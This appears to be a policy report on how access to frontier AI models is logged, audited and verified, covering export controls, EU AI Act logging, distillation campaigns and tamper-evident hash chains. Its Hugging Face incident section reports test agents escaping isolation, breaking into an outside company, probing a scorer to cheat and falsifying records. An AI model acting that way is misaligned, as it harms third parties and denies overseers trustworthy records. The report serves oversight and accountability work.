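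Anthropic later tested other models on the same material. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5. If that is right, keeping foreigners away from Fable 5 did little to keep this particular capability from them. However, Anthropic ran the tests itself and had a strong commercial interest in the result. It says government researchers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong, but that doesn't confirm its comparison of the models.

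The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic agreed to a set of security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, though it also flagged more harmless programming requests. The company promised the government earlier access to new models, faster information about serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. The published commitments don't include checking users' nationality.

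Fable 5 returned for users worldwide on 1 July, after a freeze that lasted 19 days by Anthropic's dates. The Next Web put it at roughly three weeks, and Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put it at two. The German broadcaster DW reported that the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. That kind of instruction is much easier to follow, because the developer can check a short list of organisations before giving any of them access.

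### The logs that the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires logs for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those that employers use to rank job applicants, but a general-purpose chatbot isn't high-risk merely because it is very capable.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The log has to help people recognise when the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, and monitor how it works in practice. Article 19 requires the system's provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 places much the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system.

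If a company builds a recruitment tool on a developer's model and sells it to a supermarket chain, the company is the provider of the high-risk system and the supermarket is the deployer. The model's developer could delete the API content after 30 days, so the company would have to arrange for its own logs to be kept for six months.

That log might show that version 3.1 of the tool ranked applicant 212 below applicant 40 on a certain morning, and that an error occurred five minutes earlier. It wouldn't necessarily show which recruiter was using the tool. The Act is mainly a product safety law, so its logs, like an aircraft's flight recorder, help investigators find out what went wrong with the machine, and who was using it often matters little for that purpose.

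Article 12 requires logs to identify individuals only for systems that recognize people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The people who verify results are the operator's own staff, so this rule is different from a check on a developer's customers.

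None of these duties applied yet in December 2026. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but a law that entered into force that July postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation.

### Whether any law requires KYC for model access

As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor the European Union appears to have a general law requiring developers to verify who uses their models. Ansari examined three sets of rules based on training compute (the EU AI Act, Biden's revoked executive order and Britain's emerging rules) and found no duty that applies to the use of a finished model. US sanctions law does forbid American companies to serve certain people and organisations, which gives developers a reason to check their customers, but it doesn't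 require an ID check for every user.

The November export rule comes closest in the United States. If lawyers at Katten and Jones Day are right that it covers providing models to restricted companies, a foreign data centre may have to ask an AI developer about its large Chinese business customers. Even then, the rule wouldn't cover ordinary users or models that run on chips in the United States.

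China has a broader requirement. Its rules on "deep synthesis" took effect in January 2023 and cover services that generate text, images, audio or video. Providers must verify users' real identities, which they can do with a mobile phone number, an identity card number or a company registration code. They may not let unverified users publish information through the service. A phone number is enough because Chinese phone companies must register customers under their real names.

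## How is access by staff, outside evaluators and AI agents recorded?

A developer's customer log records requests that arrive through its API and apps. Employees may use the same models through internal tools, and they can also reach things customers can't, the most sensitive being a model's weights, or learned parameters, because the developer's log doesn't cover a copy that runs elsewhere. Staff may also work with a model months before its release, or with a version that lacks some safeguards so researchers can test what it can do without them.

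In mid-2026, for example, OpenAI had a research model that only a small number of employees used and that it never intended to release. Its use would not have appeared in any customer log. OpenAI also ran GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, in cybersecurity tests without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

### What to log about employees

As well as requests to a model, a log of internal use should record who opened or copied the weights, who switched off a safeguard, and the approval for doing so. Without a record of the approval, an investigator may be unable to tell an authorised test from misuse, because both can leave the same technical traces.

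*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a record of this kind for organisations that build or adapt language models. Each entry would include the event, the time, the model version, who approved the step and why. In the paper's hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. The bank struggles to establish which version was live and who had approved it, because the information is scattered across configuration files, software logs and emails. An AI developer investigating one of its own employees could easily have the same problem.

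In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic aims to prevent dangerous use of its models within the company. According to Blockchain News, a trade site, the roadmap also commits the company to recording all critical AI development activities and using AI to search the records for insider threats. That plan may have changed, because Anthropic revises the roadmap. Its *Previous goals* lists one goal that the company removed in October 2026.

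Internal logs could also help stop a small group of company executives from misusing a powerful model. With thousands of AI agents, they could perhaps run a large hacking or surveillance operation without involving employees who might refuse or tell others. Their accounts would need the same logging as everyone else's, and they shouldn't be able to switch it off. Somebody who doesn't answer to them also has to read the log, which probably rules out the company's own security team.

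### An internal audit function

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes internal audit teams, which banks and listed companies already use. Such a team checks how well the company controls its risks and reports directly to the board. Its head, the chief audit executive, proposes a schedule of audits, typically for the next 12 months, and the board approves it. If the team found that the chief executive had used an unreleased model without approval, it could tell the board without going through management.

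This only helps if the board is willing to act against the chief executive, who may be a founder and a board member. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that genuine independence is hard to preserve in founder-led companies.

Independence also depends on who does the auditing. A company's own employees know its systems well and can examine secrets without taking them outside, but outsiders may see this as "marking one's own homework". Auditors from the safety team may check controls they helped design, unless they wait out a cooling-off period. An outside firm looks more independent, though less so if it also sells the company consultancy. It also needs access to very sensitive data. Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture, in which an internal chief audit executive brings in outside specialists and can withhold the most sensitive material from them. That seems sensible for ordinary audits, but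 if senior managers are the concern, the specialists should probably see the relevant logs themselves, because a board would find it harder to suppress a finding that outsiders know about.

The paper sorts the information that auditors might examine into four types. An audit of access to model weights could use all of them:

| Type of information | Example for model weights | What auditors can learn from it |
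|---|---|---|
| Structural | The policy on who may approve access | What the company intends |
| Procedural | The steps for granting and removing access | Whether the steps could work |
| Operational | Interviews with staff, records of past incidents | Whether staff follow the steps |
| Technical | The access log and system settings | Whether the controls work and the log is complete |

Auditors with the technical information could compare the accounts that opened the weights last month with the list of approved people, and check whether any belonged to someone who had left. Without it, they can offer only limited assurance about the company's systems, and Gomez and colleagues want them to say so. But auditors who can access the weights are also insiders who could steal them. The paper suggests giving them time-limited access in a closed environment and monitoring each session.

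High-risk areas normally get an audit once a year. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a developer could release three between audits. Quarterly audits would be more current but would take a lot of staff time away from other safety work. After an incident, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks. Software can also check logs continuously, which suits access records because nobody has to keep asking for files, but someone then has to audit the software. All of this comes from practice in other industries, and the paper doesn't test it at an AI company.

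### Outside evaluators

Developers also give access to outside organisations that test their models for dangerous capabilities. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) examines how to do this safely. It was written for RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google, and draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts. The framework covers private evaluators and independent researchers but not government regulators.

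It distinguishes six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals, its training data or the computers it runs on. It then rates each type against seven security risks, including model theft, accidental exposure, stolen credentials and "access persistence". The proposed controls follow principles such as least privilege (giving evaluators only the access they need) and time-bound access.

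These principles affect what the developer has to log. To apply least privilege, it has to record which permissions each evaluator received and for which test. Time-bound access requires an end date and an entry confirming that the access ended. Under "assume breach", the developer plans as though an attacker has already got in, so it also needs to log enough detail about each session to recognise a stolen login.

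Recording everything an evaluator does could let the developer read the test questions and train its model to pass them. One way to reduce this risk would be to log the evaluator's identity, access times and permissions by default, and open the recorded content only if there is a security concern.

### Linking an AI agent to a person

Logs of staff and evaluator access are usually designed for accounts that each belong to one person, who can do only a limited amount in an hour. This design doesn't suit AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out long tasks on someone's behalf. One employee can start thousands of agents, and they may keep running after the employee has stopped work. Some start other agents to help them. If they all use the same password or key, a log can show that one of them did something but not which one.

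The usual remedy is to give every agent its own identifier, as in the registration scheme of *How to Count AIs*. Ojewale and colleagues propose shared identifiers so that investigators can connect the records of different organisations. Inside a company, each log entry also needs to name the person or agent that the agent is acting for. These entries form a delegation chain from an action back to an account and a responsible person.

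Suppose that Maya, a researcher at an AI developer, starts 2,000 agents for a security test. Agent 417 starts a helper, which tries to reach a website outside the test:

| Field | Entry 1 | Entry 2 | Entry 3 | Entry 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | 09:00:00 | 09:00:04 | 11:26:40 | 11:31:15 |
| Who acted | Maya, staff account 2210 | Run 58 | Agent 417 | Agent 417-1 |
| On whose behalf | Her own team | Account 2210 | Run 58 | Agent 417 |
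| Action | Starts run 58 | Starts agent 417 | Starts agent 417-1 | Requests an outside website; the network refuses |
| Credential | Maya's security key | Key for run 58 | Agent 417's own key | Agent 417-1's own key |
| Model | None | Research model, version 7, safeguards off | The same | The same |
| Approval | Tom, for a pre-release test | Entry 1 | Entry 1, which allows helpers | None |

An investigator who starts from entry 4 can follow the second and third rows back to agent 417, run 58 and Maya, and see that Tom approved the test. If the agents had shared one key and had no identifiers, entry 4 could have come from any of at least 2,000 agents. The company's systems, rather than the agents, have to assign the identifiers and write the log, because an agent that could do either might give false information.

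The chain shows who was responsible for the test, but Maya didn't ask for the website and may not have known about the request. If each agent takes 500 actions, her test produces a million entries, far more than she could read. Software would have to pick out the refused request in entry 4 and alert someone who can stop the run.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well agents could exploit flaws in software. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they used an internal software store called Artifactory to exchange messages and found a way onto the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

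OpenAI let two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety research organisations, investigate at its offices for six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

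With these records, they could establish the order of the main events, which agents had coordinated the work and why others had joined. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the action that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts for the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant messages. Some of those transcripts had gaps, so the transcripts covered only a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

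The agents' reasoning was especially useful for establishing motive. Hugging Face had recovered about 17,600 actions from logs on a computer the agents had used (Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*), and inferred that the attackers wanted to steal the test's solutions. But Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked, because many had tasks that could not be solved as intended and were looking for a way to cheat.

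Other parts of the agents' activity were harder to reconstruct. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no time for each action, so the investigators had to estimate when each action happened. When the system reset an agent's working environment, some of the agent's recent activity disappeared. Agents also communicated in places that the copy of the board didn't cover. Nobody could explain why a large share of the agents stopped at about the same time on 12 July.

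The agents had chosen their own names for the board. The investigators first thought "PHASEONE" was a stage of a project, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent. It handed out hundreds of assignments, and other agents passed some of them on. Of 30 agents picked at random, nine had received work from it, directly or through others. A delegation chain like Maya's wouldn't show this, because PHASEONE hadn't started those agents. Investigators need the messages between agents as well as a record of who started whom.

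In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had also falsified the evidence by making an action or its result look different from what had happened. The investigators found only small, obvious tests of this, but they couldn't rule out subtler cases. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. That is hard to reconcile with the investigators' finding unless those logs are separate from the transcripts.

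Three people couldn't read all this material in six days, so they relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents they were studying. The main figures are probably sound because they come mostly from counting, but the accounts of what individual agents intended deserve more caution.

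### How long detection took

OpenAI had several warnings before the attack:

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent left the first message in the software store | OpenAI reports none |
| About 26 May | An internal team saw agents using the message board and the internet | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff advised that the test needn't stop |
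| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face cut off their access |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated and stopped the test |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | The two companies compared evidence |

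OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in nine days after it began and 69 days after the first message. Hugging Face noticed the attack sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits software that used a language model to sort through security signals and flagged several of them together.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as having missed or failed to act on several signs. More logging alone would not have fixed that, because the staff who handled the June alert knew that agents were using the store as a message board. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise this in early July. OpenAI had also made the problem worse by giving many agents the same key to the store, which they used to build the first board. It removed that key from new research jobs after the July outage, but agents had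 a new board running by 8 July.

OpenAI has since extended its automated monitoring of agents' reasoning and actions, which had concentrated on coding by its own staff. It aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. OpenAI says this system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about what they were doing, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

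METR has documented 44 cases of agents acting against users' intentions, escaping test environments or faking results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. It wants companies to track such incidents systematically and let independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. It also wants investigators to be able to run the models involved. In the Hugging Face case, they couldn't run the research model behind most of the attack because OpenAI had already blocked access to it.

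## Why is it hard to know who is behind continuous remote use?

OpenAI could tell whose agents had attacked Hugging Face because it had started them itself. To identify an outside customer, a developer has only an account, payment details and a network address. The person sending the requests may not have opened the account, may be in a different country from the one the address suggests, and may never have dealt with the developer.

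### Checks that get out of date

A developer that checks a customer's passport in January knows who opened the account. By June the customer may have sold the business, left the company without giving up the password, or rented the login to a stranger. Such changes are probably rare in any one month, but they add up. If each account had a 0.5% chance per month of passing to somebody else, about 11% would have done so after two years (1 − 0.995^24). The developer can repeat the check, but thorough checks take up honest customers' time, and a program that sends requests overnight can't complete an identity check itself.

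Thieves can skip the check by using a stolen key. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, describes criminals who stole businesses' AI keys from the businesses' software vendors. They used one of the keys for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, and during that time the key in the log belonged to an innocent company.

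Even if the customer is genuine, a harmful project can consist of requests that look harmless. A Chinese studio used Claude to play invented people on more than 20 dating apps that it advertised as fully human. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 of these personas talked to at least 25,000 users. The studio's instructions to the model looked like those of an ordinary role-play app, and according to Anthropic, no single exchange showed the deception or how the studio made money. To recognize the deception, someone reading the log would also have needed to know how the studio advertised its apps.

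### Inferring location and nationality

A developer infers a user's location mainly from the network address a request comes from, which may belong to a machine that only relays messages. One researcher working on bird flu in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude used rented servers in the United States to exchange thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Other users go through residential proxies, which send traffic through ordinary home internet connections. Measuring signal delay can show roughly where a chip is, but it doesn't help much here because it would locate the rented server rather than the person using it.

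Developers can also look at the country of the payment card, the language of the requests and the hours when the account is active. Each is weak evidence, since many people travel, work at night or write in a second language. Even a correct location doesn't establish the user's nationality or employer. Anthropic refuses to sell Claude to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, so whether an engineer in Singapore may use it can depend on who owns her employer.

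If the user, the reseller and the developer are in three countries, an investigator may need help from authorities in all of them. Those authorities may not agree that anyone broke the law, for example in a case of distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another. Osmonbekov (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO* that current US export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. A Chinese specialist quoted in Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) said that neither American nor Chinese law defines distillation clearly enough for anyone to sue over it.

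### Accounts that stand for other people

Many users in places that American developers don't serve buy access from proxy services, also called "transfer stations". TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* cites research by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, who found these services operating openly on the shopping site Taobao, on GitHub and on Telegram in 2026. They sold access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price, partly by splitting one subscription among dozens of users.

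Anthropic investigated an account that a reseller was using to relay requests for more than a dozen unrelated customers. One customer used it for about an hour to draft a grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox. An identity check on the account would at best have identified the reseller.

A company can also put a shell company between itself and the developer. Anthropic says the Chinese AI company MiniMax built its own proxy service this way. The shell has no obvious link to MiniMax and sells access only to models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Its registration papers could be genuine, in which case it would pass a check of those papers alone. A search for beneficial owners, which Egan and Heim wanted for large compute customers, would be more likely to find the connection.

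According to the same report, SenseTime, another Chinese AI company, bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors, so it didn't need an account to get that part of its training data.

Anthropic says Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, secretly forwarded some of its customers' requests to Claude and presented the answers as Kimi's. One customer, whom Anthropic believes was probably affiliated with the Chinese military, had uploaded surveillance data about a single person and asked whether that person was behaving abnormally. Anthropic's log would have recorded this request under a fraudulent account whose traffic Moonshot controlled, and the customer did not know that Claude was answering.

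### The campaigns disclosed in February 2026

On 23 February 2026 Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distil Claude. Together the accounts had generated over 16 million exchanges, each consisting of a request and an answer. Anthropic attributed them as follows:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it wanted from Claude | Clues to its identity |
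|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Step-by-step reasoning, grading of answers, ways to avoid politically sensitive topics | Accounts with shared payment methods and synchronised traffic; request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agent skills, coding, data analysis, image recognition | Metadata that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
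| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools by agents | Metadata, infrastructure, and timing that fitted its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared IP addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their own platforms. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

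The laboratories reached Claude through proxy services. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is an average of about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but 670 exchanges over a month would be about 22 a day, which is unremarkable for a programmer. Use per account varied a lot, however. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges, so it averaged more than 3,400 per account.

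### Linking accounts

The content of a single request wasn't suspicious either. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning, as thousands of honest customers might. The evidence was that variations of this prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of accounts. If 300 accounts send 30,000 variations, each account sends only 100 on average.

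Checking each account more carefully would have had limited value, because many of these accounts could pass as ordinary customers and the proxy networks could replace any that failed. Once Anthropic linked accounts that shared a payment method or sent requests in sync, it could treat evidence against one as evidence against the others. By September, it was trying to attribute suspicious accounts to an organisation instead of banning them one at a time.

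The September report covers seven laboratories and gives enough detail to compare how much the accounts did in four of the campaigns:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, busiest day | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days | 273 | 770,609 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, ten days | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 | About 6 |

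A simple limit on daily use might have caught Alibaba's and Zhipu's accounts, but it would have missed Moonshot's, which were no busier than those of casual users.

Linking accounts by shared details can also wrongly group separate users. Students at one university may share a network address, and employees may share a company card. Customers of the same reseller may have nothing else in common. In Alibaba's case, some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, so those accounts could not be attributed to one laboratory alone.

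### What nobody has confirmed

None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. In June 2026, Anthropic told the US Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for 28.8 million exchanges between April and June, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims that China's Alibaba used 25,000 fake accounts*. The Next Web's *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running the largest distillation campaign yet against Claude* reports that Alibaba had no comment.

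China's government has answered more directly. In the summer of 2026, the US government accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build its Kimi K3. In the official reply, translated by CSET as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, the ministry flatly denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is widespread in both countries. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former head of a SenseTime research institute, who called the accusations an attempt to curb China's technological progress. None of these replies addresses the specific evidence, such as the metadata that matched Moonshot's staff.

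The ministry is right that distillation is common. Toner (2026) told the US Senate that Google distils its smaller Gemini Flash models from its larger ones, and that academics routinely distil companies' models for research. Distillation alone is therefore not evidence of wrongdoing. Anthropic's case depends on the false accounts, the evasion of its regional restrictions and the breach of its terms.

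Some of the corroboration comes from other American developers. Google had reported more than 100,000 prompts aimed at extracting Gemini's reasoning, according to The Hacker News, and OpenAI had accused DeepSeek of distilling its models. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) made similar accusations against six Chinese companies. But Caixin Global reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had championed the agencies' investigation, so it is unclear how much of the evidence the agencies gathered themselves.

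The agencies' claim that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3 deserves some caution. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, Fable 5 had been publicly available for only about 18 days because of its suspension in June. That might be enough for the last stages of training, but in the ten days of Moonshot traffic that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of requests went to a different group of models, Claude Opus.

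Nobody outside Anthropic appears to have confirmed the figures of 24,000 accounts and 16 million exchanges. The company published its conclusions and the kinds of evidence it used, but not the account records. It competes with the laboratories it accused, and in the same post it cited the campaigns as an argument for restricting chip exports. The detail in the post and the parallel reports make large-scale distillation likely, but they don't show whether each exchange came from the laboratory Anthropic named or how much distillation improved the laboratories' models.

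### False alarms among 1.2 billion users

Distillation leaves a pattern because it requires so many requests. Someone who wants help with a single attack may need only a few hundred, all from one account, so the developer has no other accounts to link to it. The developer therefore has to judge every user individually.

Imagine a service with 1.2 billion users, of whom one in a million is a serious concern. That makes 1,200 people. The developer has a test that catches 99% of them and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else, which would be impressive for a judgement about intentions. The test finds

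1,200 × 0.99 ≈ 1,190

of the people it is looking for, and flags

(1,200,000,000 − 1,200) × 0.001 ≈ 1,200,000

who are innocent. For each person of concern, about 1,000 innocent people come under suspicion. If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each case, one round of reviews takes 200,000 hours, or more than 100 people working full time for a year. If the developer simply blocks everyone it flags, it cuts off 1.2 million customers, 99.9% of them wrongly.

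Continuous use makes false alarms a bigger problem. If the developer repeats the test every month and the errors are random, about 1.2% of innocent users, or 14 million people, will have triggered at least one false alarm after a year. If the test flags the same innocent people each time, the total stays near 1.2 million, but they come under suspicion every month.

To make half of its flags correct, the developer would need to cut the false alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. A second test could do this if it was equally accurate and its errors were independent of the first test's. Together, the two tests would flag about 1,180 people of concern and 1,200 innocent people. In practice, the errors will probably overlap. For example, a virologist whose questions trigger an automated classifier may well alarm a human reviewer too.

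With a small vetted group, the result depends on who is in it:

| | All users | 2,000 vetted users, same rate | 2,000 vetted users, higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share who are of concern | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Number of concern | 1,200 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Correctly flagged | About 1,190 | 0.002 | 2 |
| Wrongly flagged | About 1.2 million | 2 | 2 |
| Chance that a flagged person is of concern | 0.1% | 0.1% | 50% |

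If vetted users are no more dangerous than the public, a flag is just as likely to be wrong as before, but with only two people flagged, the developer can phone both and ask what they were doing. A flag is more likely to be correct in the last column, where a larger share of the group intends harm, perhaps because the restricted capability attracts such people. Vetting is supposed to keep them out, so the better it works, the less likely any particular flag is to be correct.

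Linking accounts also reduces the problem. Among accounts that share a payment method with a known proxy service, presumably far more than one in a million are of concern, so when the same test flags one of these accounts, it is much more likely to be correct.

### Use that leaves no log with the developer

All of this depends on the requests reaching a provider that keeps a log and is willing to act on it. Users can avoid that by running an open-weight model on their own machines. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in half a byte, needs 500 gigabytes. A server with eight H100 chips has 640 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave some room for the conversations. A chip registry would show that someone owns the server but not what they ask the model. Eight chips are also far below the 758 at which the US remote-access rule applies. Ansari notes that further training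 by the user may also remove any safeguards built into the model.

Users of foreign services leave logs, but American and European investigators often cannot obtain them. China requires its providers to verify users' identities, so Chinese authorities may be able to trace a request to a Chinese chatbot more easily than American authorities can trace a request to Claude.

Open-weight models still trail the best closed ones. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, gave Claude Opus 5.5 58 points on its Intelligence Index in September 2026, the highest score at the time. SiliconANGLE reported that Xiaomi claimed 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of Zhipu's GLM-5.3 at 45 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 at 44. The gap of about 12 points doesn't convert directly into a lag in months, and a model can be further behind on one skill than on another. An overall score therefore can't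 show how long open-weight models will lack a particular dangerous capability.

Anthropic accuses the makers of all three open-weight models of distilling Claude. If it is right, these models are as close to closed models as they are partly because their makers got past the controls on the closed ones.

### Whether partial coverage raises costs

Supporters of logging can reply that it doesn't need to cover everything. The most capable models run on the servers of a few companies, so anyone who isn't allowed to use these models has to open false accounts, pay a reseller or settle for a weaker model. Each ban delays these users and costs them money.

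There is some evidence for this. Anthropic says Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China, tried to extract Fable's hacking skills and gave up after the model's safeguards degraded its attempts. The bird-flu researcher got answers only from Anthropic's weakest group of models, because Anthropic's classifiers blocked such work on the stronger ones. Anthropic also hasn't observed any distillation attempts against its Mythos models, which only approved partners can use.

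However, the obstacle in the first two cases was a safeguard that refused or weakened answers. Logs helped Anthropic see what was happening and may help it improve the safeguards, but the researcher's false identity held up for weeks. Zhipu switched not only to an older Claude model but also to another American developer's leading model, because its staff thought those models had weaker safeguards. An obstacle that only one developer imposes may mostly send determined users to its competitors.

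Banning false accounts has not made large-scale access impractical. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Anthropic attributed 151 million exchanges to Alibaba alone between May and July 2026, over nine times the total it had reported for three laboratories in February, though better detection may explain part of the increase. Individual users also had a financial reason to break the rules, because resold access cost a tenth of the official price.

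The argument therefore works better for models with a short list of approved users than for models that anyone can sign up for. Even for restricted models, logging only delays access until an open-weight model can do the same things. The delay is more useful if people use the time, for example to fix the software flaws that closed models can already find.

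## How can an outsider check that a log is complete and unaltered?

Even if Anthropic had published its account records along with its distillation figures, an outsider couldn't have known whether they were complete and unaltered, because whoever keeps an access log can usually edit it too. A log can mislead an outsider in three ways:

| What went wrong | Example | What can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
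| Someone altered an entry | Account 3105 copied a model's weights, but the log now names account 2210 | A hash (a kind of fingerprint) of the log that an outsider holds |
| Someone deleted an entry | The log no longer mentions the copying | The same hash |
| Nobody recorded the event | Account 3105 copied the weights through a machine that keeps no log | Evidence from outside the log, such as power use |

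Detecting altered or deleted log entries takes little computation, and cryptographers have known how to do it for decades. It is much harder to detect an event that was never logged.

### Hash chains

A hash function turns a text of any length into a short string called a hash, typically 32 bytes long. The same text always produces the same hash, and changing even one letter produces a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash, so an outsider who holds only the hash can later tell whether the text has changed.

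In a hash chain, the keeper computes each new hash from the new entry and the previous hash:

h_t = Hash(entry_t ‖ h_(t−1))

The symbol ‖ means joining the two together. Here is a short log of who handled a model's weights, with made-up hashes of four characters:

| Entry | Event | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:02, account 2210 opens the weights | 7c1f |
| 2 | 11:15, account 3105 copies the weights | e08a |
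| 3 | 14:40, account 2210 closes the weights | 52d9 |
| 4 | 16:05, account 1187 switches off a safeguard | b3f4 |

Suppose the keeper changes 3105 to 2210 in entry 2. The hash of that entry is no longer e08a, so the hash of entry 3 changes, and then the hash of entry 4. *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI* (2026) proves that altering one record invalidates every later hash in a chain that records how a model's weights change over time.

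A keeper who controls the whole log can recalculate all the hashes after the change, which takes a computer about a second for a million entries. The keeper could also drop entry 4, since the first three still fit together. A chain therefore protects against the keeper only if an outsider holds a recent hash. If a regulator has noted that the log had four entries and ended in b3f4, the keeper can't produce a different version of those entries that matches.

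Hash chains can also work with retention limits. If an entry contains only a hash of the conversation, the developer can delete the conversation after 30 days without breaking the chain. A customer who kept a copy could still prove what the conversation said. The developer should add random characters to the text before hashing it, because otherwise anyone could guess a short text and test the guess against the hash.

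### Merkle trees

To check a single entry in a hash chain, an outsider needs data on every later entry, which means half a million on average for a log of a million. A Merkle tree avoids most of this work. For a log of eight entries, the keeper builds it as follows:

1. Hash each entry, which gives h1 to h8.
2. Hash these in pairs, which gives h12, h34, h56 and h78. For example, h12 = Hash(h1 ‖ h2).
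3. Hash the results in pairs, which gives h1234 and h5678.
4. Hash these two together, which gives a single hash, the root.

The root depends on every entry, so a regulator who holds it can detect a change to any of them. The regulator can also check one entry without seeing the rest. To show that entry 3 is in the log, the keeper sends it with h4, h12 and h5678. The regulator hashes entry 3 to get h3, hashes h3 with h4 to get h34, hashes h12 with h34 to get h1234, and hashes h1234 with h5678 to get a root. If this matches the root the regulator already holds, entry 3 was in the log.

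An inclusion proof, which shows that a given entry is in the log, needs about log2 n hashes for a log of n entries, so three for eight entries and 20 for a million. At 32 bytes each, 20 hashes come to 640 bytes. *Right to History* (2026), which proposes such a log for the actions of AI agents, cites a system that needs only 3 KB of proof for 80 million events.

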